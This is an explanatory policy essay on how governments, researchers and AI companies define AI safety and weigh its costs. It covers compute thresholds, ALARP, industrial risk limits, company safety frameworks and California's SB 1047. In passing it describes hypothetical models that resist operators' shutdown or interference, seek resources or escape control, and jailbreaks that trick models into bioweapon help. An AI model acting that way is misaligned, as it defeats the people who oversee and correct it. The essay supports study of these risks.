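# What governments mean by AI safety and how much cost they accept for it

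## Frontier AI, acceptable risk and the costs of safety rules

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, most of them American or Chinese. One model may write software, summarise contracts and help plan a laboratory experiment, and its developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with it. Governments worry most about rare, severe cases in which a model helps someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot stop it.

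Many governments want frontier AI to be safe, but they disagree about which harms make it unsafe. They also differ in their "cost tolerance", meaning how much expense, delay or lost capability they will impose on developers, or accept for their own economies, to prevent those harms. The two disagreements affect each other. The harms that policymakers choose to count determine which benefits they attribute to a rule, and if they limit the rule's cost, some risk remains that someone must then classify as safe.

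The duties vary less than the arguments about them. A developer typically has to publish a safety framework, a written account of how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. It also has to carry out the risk assessments, add safeguards (usually called mitigations) where the results are bad, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents to an authority. Some governments also want third-party evaluation, in which an independent organisation tests the model or audits the company.

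### Which models the rules cover

A legislature that wants to regulate only the most capable models needs a test that a developer can apply before anyone knows what a model can do. Most have chosen the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates this amount by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. By this rule, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold in the European Union's AI Act and below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law.

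FLOP thresholds are attractive mainly because they are easy to apply, but they measure the computation used to train a model rather than its capabilities. As algorithms improve, developers can get more capability from the same computation, so a threshold fixed in statute exempts increasingly capable models. A model above the threshold is not necessarily dangerous, but its developer must assess whether it is. Some legislatures add a revenue test, which spares small companies and university laboratories the heavier duties.

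### What the rules cost and who pays

Compliance cost is what a developer spends on staff time, testing, audits, security and legal work to meet a rule. The developer passes on what it can to customers. Much of the cost is the same for small and large firms, so it is a greater burden on small ones.

A delayed release loses the developer sales and leaves customers without the product in the meantime. Under the *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a company may count production it loses permanently as a cost, but for production it only postpones, it may count little more than the interest. Oil left in the ground while engineers work on a platform, for example, can still be sold afterwards. But rivals overtake a frontier model within months, so a three-month delay can take away a large part of the time in which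 it earns money, and the developer has a fair case for treating those sales as lost.

Safeguards can also make a model less useful. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will block some vaccine researchers too. This harms the researchers and anyone waiting for the vaccine, but no compliance budget includes that harm.

A developer's shareholders pay for fines, and only after a breach. Even companies that comply pay the fees that fund a regulator, and where the law charges no fee, taxpayers cover the regulator's budget. When investment moves abroad, the country loses jobs and tax revenue, while the company that moved may lose nothing. Nobody can observe the investment that would have happened under a milder law, so estimates of this cost rely heavily on what companies say they would have done.

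The estimated cost of a safety rule depends a good deal on whose costs officials count. HSE tells its inspectors to count only the costs that the company itself incurs. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the Treasury's manual for appraising public policy, covers costs and benefits to British society as a whole. The costs of the frustrated vaccine researcher and the departed laboratory would therefore count under the Treasury's approach but not under HSE's.

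### Safety as tolerable risk

Engineers have long accepted that something can be safe and still carry some risk. *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who write safety standards for any kind of product. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and harm covers injury or damage to people's health, and damage to property or the environment. Tolerable risk is the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society", and the guide treats "acceptable risk" as a synonym.

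ISO/IEC list cost effectiveness among the factors for setting the tolerable level of risk, along with the values of society and the search for a balance between absolute safety and what is achievable. They also tell standard-writers to review the level when new technology or knowledge makes improvements economically feasible. If somebody finds a cheaper guard for a saw, the same saw that counted as safe last year may therefore not count as safe this year.

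This view of safety is at least as old as ISO/IEC (1990), which defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm" and included a note about finding the most favourable balance between several factors. ISO/IEC now advise writers to avoid the word "safety" where they can, because the public tends to take it as a guarantee. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

A government that says frontier AI must be safe has therefore not settled how much risk may remain or what cost is too high. (AI researchers and companies also use "safe" in several other senses, which adds to the confusion.) Regulators in other fields have answered those questions in three main ways.

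### Cost-benefit analysis, ALARP and precaution

In cost-benefit analysis, an official converts everything to money and adopts a measure if its benefits exceed its costs. To include deaths, British officials use the value of a prevented fatality, which is the price of a small change in risk rather than of any particular person's life. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay £20 to cut their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay £2 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a prevented fatality would be £2 million. Many people dislike putting a price on death, but the Treasury argues in *The Green Book 2026* that leaving the figure out would treat human safety as worth nothing.

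The Treasury also tells officials not to reject a proposal merely because its ratio of benefits to costs falls below some number, even below one, since it may have large benefits that nobody can price. For example, officials usually compare defence proposals by the cost of achieving a given result, without estimating the monetary value of peace.

British health and safety law requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 judgment about a rock fall in a mine. A company must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave out a safety measure only if it shows that these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two deliberately easy examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised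 knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

Unlike in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company may have to pay for a safety measure even when the costs exceed the benefits. How far they can exceed them is unclear, since the courts have given no authoritative list of factors and HSE has no formula. HSE does have rules of thumb, which go back to its evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. For risks to workers, costs may reach about three times the benefits before a company can refuse. For risks to the public, the factor is 2 where the risk is low and 10 where it is high. A judgment that HSE cites also gives cost less weight as the risk grows.

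Most companies don't compare a risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it, because HSE accept established good practice as sufficient proof of compliance. A new technology has no established good practice, so the company has to make the comparison from first principles. HSE also warn inspectors not to assume that a precaution is reasonably practicable just because a few ambitious firms have adopted it. If the same approach were applied to frontier AI, one careful developer's precautions would not set the legal standard for the rest.

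The European Commission took Britain to court over ALARP, arguing that an EU directive on workplace safety left no room for "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE replied that some other member states write absolute duties into law and let their courts apply proportionality afterwards. The Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's case in 2007. HSE's point matters when comparing the text of AI laws, because a duty that looks absolute may have a cost limit that appears only in enforcement.

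Precaution is meant for risks that nobody can estimate well. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where damage may be serious or irreversible, scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures. The word "cost-effective" meant that they could still take cost into account. Some versions of precaution are stricter. The Delaney Clause, a 1958 American law, barred regulators from approving any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, whatever its dose or benefits. The standard objection to precaution is that going without something also does harm. If a regulator withholds a medicine until every doubt is gone, some patients it would have cured will die.

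HSE combine the three in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which sorts risks into bands. Risks in the top band are unacceptable, and no saving can justify them outside exceptional circumstances. Risks in the middle band are tolerable if the company keeps them as low as reasonably practicable. Risks in the bottom band are "broadly acceptable", and the regulator would not usually ask for further reductions. HSE therefore distinguish "tolerable" from "acceptable", while ISO/IEC treat them as the same. Outright bans are rare, but Britain has banned the manufacture of the industrial chemical 2-naphthylamine since 1967, because it is a potent carcinogen that passes easily into the air and no method of control inspired confidence.

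### Limits in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines

HSE sets its bands by the yearly risk of death. The most a worker should face is 1 in 1,000. For members of the public, who bear the risk for somebody else's benefit, the limit is 1 in 10,000. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both groups. For a single accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site, HSE regards a frequency above 1 in 5,000 a year as intolerable.

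Risks rarely reach these limits. In 1999–2000 the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 in British construction and 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), far below the limit for workers. HSE also considered more than average risk. The public's risk of dying from domestic gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, well within the lowest band, but public anger at landlords who skipped safety checks led HSE to pursue them anyway.

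*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares four other industries. In all four, a government agency sets the acceptable level of risk, and companies must prove that they meet it. The agencies express their limits in very different units.

| Field | Who sets the limit | The limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, United States | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Damage to a reactor core: below 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year. Large release of radiation: below 1 in a million |
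| Nuclear power, France | The national nuclear regulator | Reactor failure: 1 in 100,000 per reactor each year |
| Nuclear power, United Kingdom | Office for Nuclear Regulation | Mainly ALARP, judged site by site |
| Aviation, United States | Federal Aviation Administration | Failure of a critical system: below 1 in a billion flight hours |
| Food | National agencies and the EU | Acceptable daily intakes for chemicals, and maximum pesticide residues (in the EU, 0.01 milligrams per kilogram where no specific limit exists) |
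| Medicines | National medicines agencies | No single figure; benefits to patients must outweigh the risks |

A hundred reactors exactly at the American limit would produce, on average, one damaged core in a century. An aircraft flying continuously at the aviation limit would have a critical failure on average once every 114,000 years or so. Medicines have no comparable number because the person who takes the risk also gets the benefit. A patient with cancer may reasonably accept side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill. This reasoning applies poorly to the worst AI harms, because the victims of an engineered epidemic may never have used the model that helped cause it. They are in the same position as people who live beside a chemical plant.

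Developers have mostly decided for themselves how much risk from frontier AI is acceptable. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) called this a political question that companies were answering because regulation was lacking. California's later law requires large developers to publish risk thresholds but lets them choose their own. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to this arrangement. They distinguish risk tolerance, the amount of risk that a society will withstand, from the risk threshold, the level above which somebody has to act. They take their model from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that technologists in a democracy should supply only the numbers. On their account, AI companies and AI safety organisations have also taken over the decision about how much risk to accept.

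Their paper is a polemic, mostly about military AI, but British practice supports the division of labour they defend. HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 goes back to studies of the industrial installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Specialists estimated the risk, Parliament discussed their reports, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

Nuclear engineers can calculate a system's failure rate from the known failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. For some AI risks, Caputo and colleagues report that the error bars on any such estimate are unacceptably wide, and that developers have relied instead on tests of what a model can do. American state laws on frontier AI reflect this lack of reliable estimates. They set a threshold for catastrophic harm, measured in deaths, injuries or dollars, but no limit on its yearly probability.

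### A worked example

Suppose that a safety measure costs £2 million and works for ten years. Without it, an accident that kills 100 people has a probability of 1 in 1,000 each year. With it, the probability is 1 in 10,000. The yearly chance falls by 0.0009, and 0.0009 × 100 deaths × 10 years gives 0.9 lives saved on average. At £2 million a life the benefit is £1.8 million. (HSE used £1,336,800 in 2003. Prices and incomes have risen enough since then to make £2 million, if anything, a little low.)

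Under simple cost-benefit analysis, the company should not buy the measure, because it would spend £2 million to gain £1.8 million. Under ALARP, the company must buy it, because the cost is 1.11 times the benefit and even the lowest of HSE's rules of thumb would require spending up to twice the benefit, or £3.6 million. For high risks to the public, the factor is 10 and the limit is £18 million. Discounting future benefits at 1.5 per cent a year, the highest rate HSE allowed in its 2003 figures, lowers the benefit to about £1.66 million but changes neither conclusion.

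At a chemical works, a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of killing 100 people would be five times HSE's limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths. HSE does not let a company use cost-benefit analysis to defend an intolerable risk, so the company would have to reduce the risk whatever the ratio of costs to benefits.

This calculation assumes that the starting risk is known to be 1 in 1,000 a year. Suppose instead that some experts put it at 1 in 100 and others at 1 in 100,000, and that the measure still cuts it tenfold. On the higher estimate, the measure saves 9 lives, worth £18 million. On the lower one, it saves 0.009 of a life, worth £18,000, and the cost is 111 times the benefit, which is grossly disproportionate by any of HSE's rules of thumb. A precautionary regulator would act on the higher estimate until someone disproved it. Frontier AI is much closer to this case than to one where the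 risk is known, and disagreement about the probability can matter far more than disagreement about how generous the rule should be.

The calculation so far counts only deaths, but HSE's checklist also gives prices for injuries. Its example of an explosion at a chemical plant has two permanent injuries, five serious ones and ten slight ones for every death. In the same proportions, an accident that kills 100 people would permanently injure 200, seriously injure 500 and slightly injure 1,000. At HSE's 2003 prices, those injuries come to about £52 million. The measure lowers the chance of the accident by 0.009 over the ten years, so avoiding the injuries is worth about £470,000. Including injuries raises the total benefit to £2.27 million, and the measure now passes simple cost-benefit analysis.

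HSE let a company add environmental damage, evacuation and decontamination. Other harms have no standard price. Caputo and colleagues name damage to fundamental rights and to the information environment as harms that seem qualitative by nature. The EU's AI Act protects fundamental rights, among other things, but Guide 51 doesn't include rights in its definition of harm. When a benefit has no price, the Treasury suggests working out how much it would need to be worth for the proposal to break even, then asking whether that value is plausible. In the version that counts only deaths, the measure falls £200,000 short of breaking even. An official who believes that it also protects people from unlawful surveillance, for example, only has to decide whether ten years of that protection is worth at least £200,000.

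The list of costs can grow in the same way. Suppose the measure also delays a product, and users lose £3 million of benefit while they wait. On the Treasury's method the cost rises to £5 million against £2.27 million of benefit, so the measure fails again. HSE's method does not count the users' loss, so the company still has to pay.

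## What researchers and companies mean by AI safety

ISO/IEC defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. This definition is easiest to apply to a product with a known use, such as a saw. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and researchers disagree about which of the resulting harms "safety" should cover. Some include every harm, while others limit it to catastrophes, to failures in a particular use, or to accidents as opposed to attacks. Companies have their own definitions, which increasingly matter in law because California and the European Union now base their rules partly on developers' own safety frameworks.

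### Any harm or only catastrophe

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give the broadest definition in *What Is AI Safety?* Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI. This includes studies of why a hiring program rejects women and of whether a future model might resist shutdown. It excludes some work on AI, such as a political theorist's study of whether a government may legitimately hand decisions to a machine, because that question is about authority rather than harm.

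Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that many AI safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but argue that two common ways of describing the field conflict with it. Researchers and organisations often describe AI safety as only or mainly concerned with catastrophic risks from future systems. For example, the founders of the AI Alignment Forum, a website where many of these researchers discuss their work, say they created it "foremost" because misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. Other researchers treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which excludes work that does not use engineering methods, such as philosophical arguments about what an intelligent machine would want, or proposals to license large training runs.

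Their best argument against restricting the field to catastrophes is that mild and extreme harms often have the same cause. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training text contained such things. Methods for working out what happens inside a model, or for training it on human preferences, help with both. Some of the feared catastrophes are also larger versions of familiar harms. For example, AI permanently depriving citizens of political power would be an extreme case of the damage to democracy that misinformation researchers already study.

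They also argue that the broad definition would prevent more harm. A research community that followed it would choose projects by how much harm each was likely to prevent, whereas one that restricted itself to catastrophes, or to engineering, would pass over some good projects before anyone compared them. If work on catastrophes really does prevent the most harm, it would still come first. (Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it doesn't.)

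I think the comparison is tilted from the start.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini assume that the broad community ranks its projects correctly, and no restricted community can beat a correct ranking. In practice, funders and officials have to guess at the ranking, and experts disagree widely about how likely the worst harms are. A specialised community may do better because it keeps working on a risk that a general ranking would neglect.

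The case for treating catastrophic risk separately is that nobody can learn about it by trial and error. Older industries became safer largely by studying their accidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI-enabled biological weapon, or a system that escapes control, could do irreversible or global harm and leave no chance to improve afterwards. People who worry about loss of control also argue that as AI systems get better at long tasks without supervision, they may come to seek resources and resist interference, because both help with almost any goal. A small mistake in the goal would then matter a great deal, and researchers have already seen simpler systems learn goals that their designers did not intend.

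There is also a practical case for using separate terms. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, the technology journalist Albergotti (2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about human extinction from AI for more than a decade. Yudkowsky wants one name for stopping AI from killing everyone and another for making sure that banks' AI systems lend fairly, because the problems need different thinking. Albergotti adds that America's workplace safety regulator does not also have to prevent discrimination, retrain workers or cut carbon emissions. If officials use one term to cover both bioweapons and the ethnic diversity of computer-generated pictures, voters who object to rules about the pictures may come to oppose rules about bioweapons too.

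In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the community that uses "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote their finding that its members are generally interested in "preventing catastrophic long-term events" that machine learning systems might set off. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang 2024) draws on the same study to describe a culture that concentrates on the technical problem of alignment and expects either extraordinary benefits or ruin. Wang traces this culture to transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits, and to cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people. This history helps explain why some engineers who build safe systems feel that the phrase "AI safety" belongs to another community,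 though it does not make that community's worry wrong.

### Safety engineering, accidents and attacks

Engineers usually ask whether a system is safe for a stated purpose. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) likewise ties safety to use, defining AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". An engineer assessing a driverless car can name a hazard, such as misreading a "slow down" sign in fog, and estimate how often it will happen and how severe the harm will be. The people affected can help decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Habli would allow the list of harms to include discrimination and threats to democracy, as long as this does not displace the specialised methods for physical and psychological harm.

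This approach has a long record in other industries, but it fits a general-purpose model badly. Habli notes that developers often avoid stating a purpose for the model, and that a hospital that later chooses one usually cannot inspect the model or its training data to judge how likely it is to fail. Khlaaf and West conclude that nobody can certify such a model as safe in general. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and they have no test for vehicles of every kind. Approving each use separately would work for a model that helps doctors with diagnosis, but it would do less to stop someone from using a model to help make a weapon, because that person would not apply for approval.

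*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) sorts harms by intent instead. It defines safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as withstanding deliberate attack, and explains the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a number calculated from the message, which the recipient recalculates to check for accidental errors. An attacker can alter the message and recalculate the checksum to match, so guarding against deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key. The argument for keeping the two terms separate is that accidents and attacks call for different defences. A driverless car may drive well but be easy to hack, and a medical system may be secure against hackers but give some patients worse advice because its data is biased.

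The distinction is hard to apply to some of the harms that governments fear most. If someone tricks a model into explaining how to make a virus more dangerous, Lin and colleagues would call the trick a security failure. If the model answers without being tricked, nobody has attacked it, but the user's intention and the result are the same. Lin and colleagues accept that misuse often lies where safety and security overlap, and they note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 includes malicious use under safety.

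The four definitions sort the same cases differently:

| Definition | A hiring tool unfairly rejects women | A user tricks a model into helping with a bioweapon | A future model resists its operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing any harm (Harding and Kirk-Giannini) | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Preventing catastrophe | Not safety | Safety | Safety |
| Engineering for a stated use (Habli) | Safety, if the risk is unacceptable in that use | Security, because somebody meant the harm | Hard to assess without a stated use |
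| Avoiding unintended harm (Lin and colleagues) | Safety | Security | Safety |

### Whether the meaning has widened

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that the meaning of safety has broadened as AI has advanced. The paper borrows the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words about harm tend to cover more over time. "Bullying" once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a more powerful child. Its meaning spread vertically, to milder acts that may be unintended or happen only once, and horizontally, to new settings such as offices and the internet.

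Fearnley and Habli start from conventional safety science, which deals mainly with harm to health, property and the environment. Vertical creep has lowered the threshold for what counts as harm to health. Engineers used to concentrate on death, injury and severe trauma, whereas some researchers now want to test chatbots for their effect on users' emotional wellbeing. Horizontal creep has added different kinds of harm, such as the harm done when a lending system disadvantages people of one race. Fearnley and Habli also treat human extinction as a horizontal addition, so on their account the catastrophic meaning of AI safety is no more traditional than the social one.

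They do not say whether the change is good overall. A longer list of harms encourages developers to look for risks they would have missed and to state which ones they have dealt with. It also causes disputes about what the field should cover. After the British government's AI summit in 2023, John Tasioulas, who directs an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, complained that the summit's declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

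Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that academics, and later the trust and safety teams at technology companies, had instead defined AI safety broadly from the beginning. In her view, the British government narrowed the definition in 2023 by setting up an institute for technical problems with future advanced AI, while the American government kept the broad one by including teenagers' mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers. Albergotti, however, writes that for most of the previous decade a small group used "AI safety" for largely theoretical catastrophes, and people who studied bias or surveillance thought they worked in separate fields.

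Nelson is describing a body of work and Albergotti is describing a phrase, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to. Nelson's British example is also weaker than it looks, because Fearnley and Habli quote the same institute listing biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things that matter for safety.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) counted papers to find out what the field studies. They searched two large academic indexes, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined a term for AI, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life. They ended the search on 1 November 2023 and added papers by following citations from 11 influential ones. This gave them 2,783 papers. They dropped any that were not mainly about AI, did not give the need for safe algorithms as a motive, or applied only to one narrow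 field, which left 383, about one in seven.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the risks in these papers into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that cause a system to make mistakes. The next most common were, in order, poor monitoring, badly specified systems, weak control over a system's goals, unsafe exploration (a system that learns by trial and error may try something dangerous), adversarial attacks, and data that change over time. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included the papers on existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is largely a continuation of older engineering work. They worry that presenting it as a project about extinction will drive away people who do not share the philosophies often associated with that project, such as longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future.

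The review is good evidence that academics do a lot of work on ordinary failures, but weaker evidence about what people mean by "AI safety", because a search for "robust" will find many papers on noisy data whose authors may never have used the phrase. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they also left out the online forums where much of the discussion of catastrophic risk takes place, and most papers that had not been peer reviewed. They therefore undercounted the community that Ahmed and colleagues studied.

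Lawmakers have to choose a meaning of AI safety, whatever the term's history. Wang compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill about mass casualties and very large financial losses. The Blueprint calls for independent audits, narrow use of data and protection against discrimination. A model could pass either test and fail the other. One that turns down loan applicants because of their race may pose no risk of mass casualties, and one that treats applicants fairly might help somebody attack a power grid. The costs would also differ, because a company following the Blueprint would spend money on checking everyday decisions, while a company under SB 1047 would spend it on preventing a few extreme events.

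Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", something that lets groups work together without agreeing on exactly what it means. Such a term is useful to a government that wants civil rights lawyers and biosecurity experts to support the same policy, but less useful to an official who has to decide whether a particular model may go on sale.

### How companies define severe risk

Khlaaf and West complain that companies decide how much risk everyone else must bear, and they base this complaint on a comparison with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, the risk analyst they admire, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he took to be a level people accept in everyday life. Governments have agreed on no such figure for AI. Khlaaf and West add that companies describe their own standards in language borrowed from engineering. For instance, a safety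 case is traditionally a structured argument that a system meets an existing limit, but they object that Google DeepMind uses safety cases to help set the limit.

Stelling and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI provide a way to test the complaint. They assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish one. They scored each company from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have scored 51% overall.

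Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. No company stated the largest risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, and hardly any described asking outsiders where the limit should be. Khlaaf and West are therefore right that the public has had little say, but the companies have not set a precise tolerance either. Eight of the 12 at least partially described the harm they would not accept, but companies often relied on words such as "severe", which nobody can measure. They name capabilities that would worry them and safeguards they would then add, and in effect they tolerate whatever risk remains.

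Engineers in other fields are far more specific. Khlaaf and West describe a widely used scheme in which a system at the highest safety level must fail less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. None of the 12 AI companies had set this kind of measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).

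The scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies wrote in their frameworks, so a careful company with a brief document scores badly, and a company that breaks its promises can score well. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. The criteria are deliberately more demanding than anything the industry has achieved, and the scoring involves judgment. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

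Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic replaced the version that SaferAI scored in February 2026. In the scored versions, the companies described the harm they wanted to prevent in very different ways:

| Company | Severe harm in the scored framework |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |
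| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", with no definition |
| Anthropic | Catastrophic harm that a model makes much easier to cause than other available tools do |

An attack that killed 500 people would be well above xAI's threshold and below OpenAI's. Google DeepMind gave no number, and it declined to set acceptance criteria for misaligned models because it considered its thresholds for them exploratory. Of the 12 companies, most tracked two to four types of risk from among cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control. Cohere left out the risk of AI acting autonomously because it considered the research immature, which a precautionary regulator would treat as a reason for more care.

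Anthropic and OpenAI also let their safeguards depend on what rivals do. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI included a similar clause about marginal risk. Meta asked whether its model would "uniquely enable" a disaster, which a model cannot do if a rival's model already makes the disaster possible.

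There is a reasonable argument for such clauses, since a careful company gives up sales and prevents few attacks if criminals can already get what they want from a competitor. But suppose a rival's unguarded model creates a 1 in 100 chance of disaster each year, and a second company's unguarded model raises this to 1.1 in 100. The second company can truthfully call its contribution small. If the rival then restored its safeguards, most of the danger would remain because criminals could switch to the second model, so the rival could use the same reasoning to leave its own safeguards off. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies could weaken their standards together in this way. The clauses can let one careless firm release the others from their precautions, whereas Britain's ALARP rule does not automatically hold every firm to the precautions of an ambitious one.

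The most expensive commitment in a company's safety framework is to stop developing or running an AI system. OpenAI committed to halting development at its critical capability thresholds, Anthropic to pausing the training of more capable models, and Meta to stopping if its safeguards failed. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. These four companies scored highest on this criterion, at 50% each, and most of the others made weaker commitments or none.

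Companies describe how their models should behave in everyday use in other documents. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public account of how its models should behave, covers following instructions, avoiding harm and being honest. This is much broader than the meaning of safety in OpenAI's framework, which concerns catastrophic harm. A model could fall short of the Model Spec by misleading a single user.

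### What three executives would accept from regulators

By mid-July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three want independent outsiders to test the most capable models before release. They also want a single American-led body to set standards, instead of a patchwork of state or national rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) adds that all three cite dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, and that none wants a broad crackdown on AI. In effect, they take safety to mean preventing catastrophes, which confines the cost to a few large developers.

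Researchers and companies disagree about how much an outside body should be able to cost AI developers. Amodei proposes a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. The agency could block or reverse a release if the model did not meet "high standards of safety", which the agency would still have to turn into specific limits. According to The Decoder, qualified third parties would test for cyberattack capability, help with biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A developer whose model failed could lose its entire return on that model.

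Hassabis prefers something like FINRA, the private body that polices Wall Street with industry funding and oversight from a federal regulator. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. A month's delay matters when rivals can overtake a model within several months, although a developer that shares its model while finishing its own tests may lose little time. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks, which could set developers back further.

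OpenAI's position on this point is the least restrictive for developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the evaluator cannot block a release under the federal framework OpenAI published in June 2026. OpenAI would still accept the expense of outside testing.

Altman still called Hassabis's plan "thoughtful", as did Elon Musk, Fortune (2026) reports. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed technology regulation, thought it better than direct government regulation. Even companies that reserve the right to relax their own safeguards have a reason to ask for rules. A company that delays a model on its own loses customers to its rivals, and it would lose fewer if they had to delay too. For the same reason, companies have a motive to want rules that also bind developers abroad, and all three executives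 want the American-led body to have international reach.

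## California's vetoed bill and the narrower law that followed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take care to prevent catastrophes and to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a narrower law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener of San Francisco. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to follow what they publish, but lets them decide most of the content.

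### What SB 1047 would have required

The duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. They also applied to any model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

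The cost test spared startups and universities, but it made coverage depend on the price of computing. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run just over 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million, so the duties apply. If the rent falls to $1.40, the same run costs $97 million and the duties don't apply, although the model is just as dangerous. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold by regulation, but it could have adjusted the $100 million threshold only for inflation.

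The bill was about "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable gravity were also covered. Legislators did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass".

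Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity measures, a written safety protocol that an outsider could check, and the ability to shut the model down promptly. A full shutdown would have meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that others had downloaded. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records good enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally.

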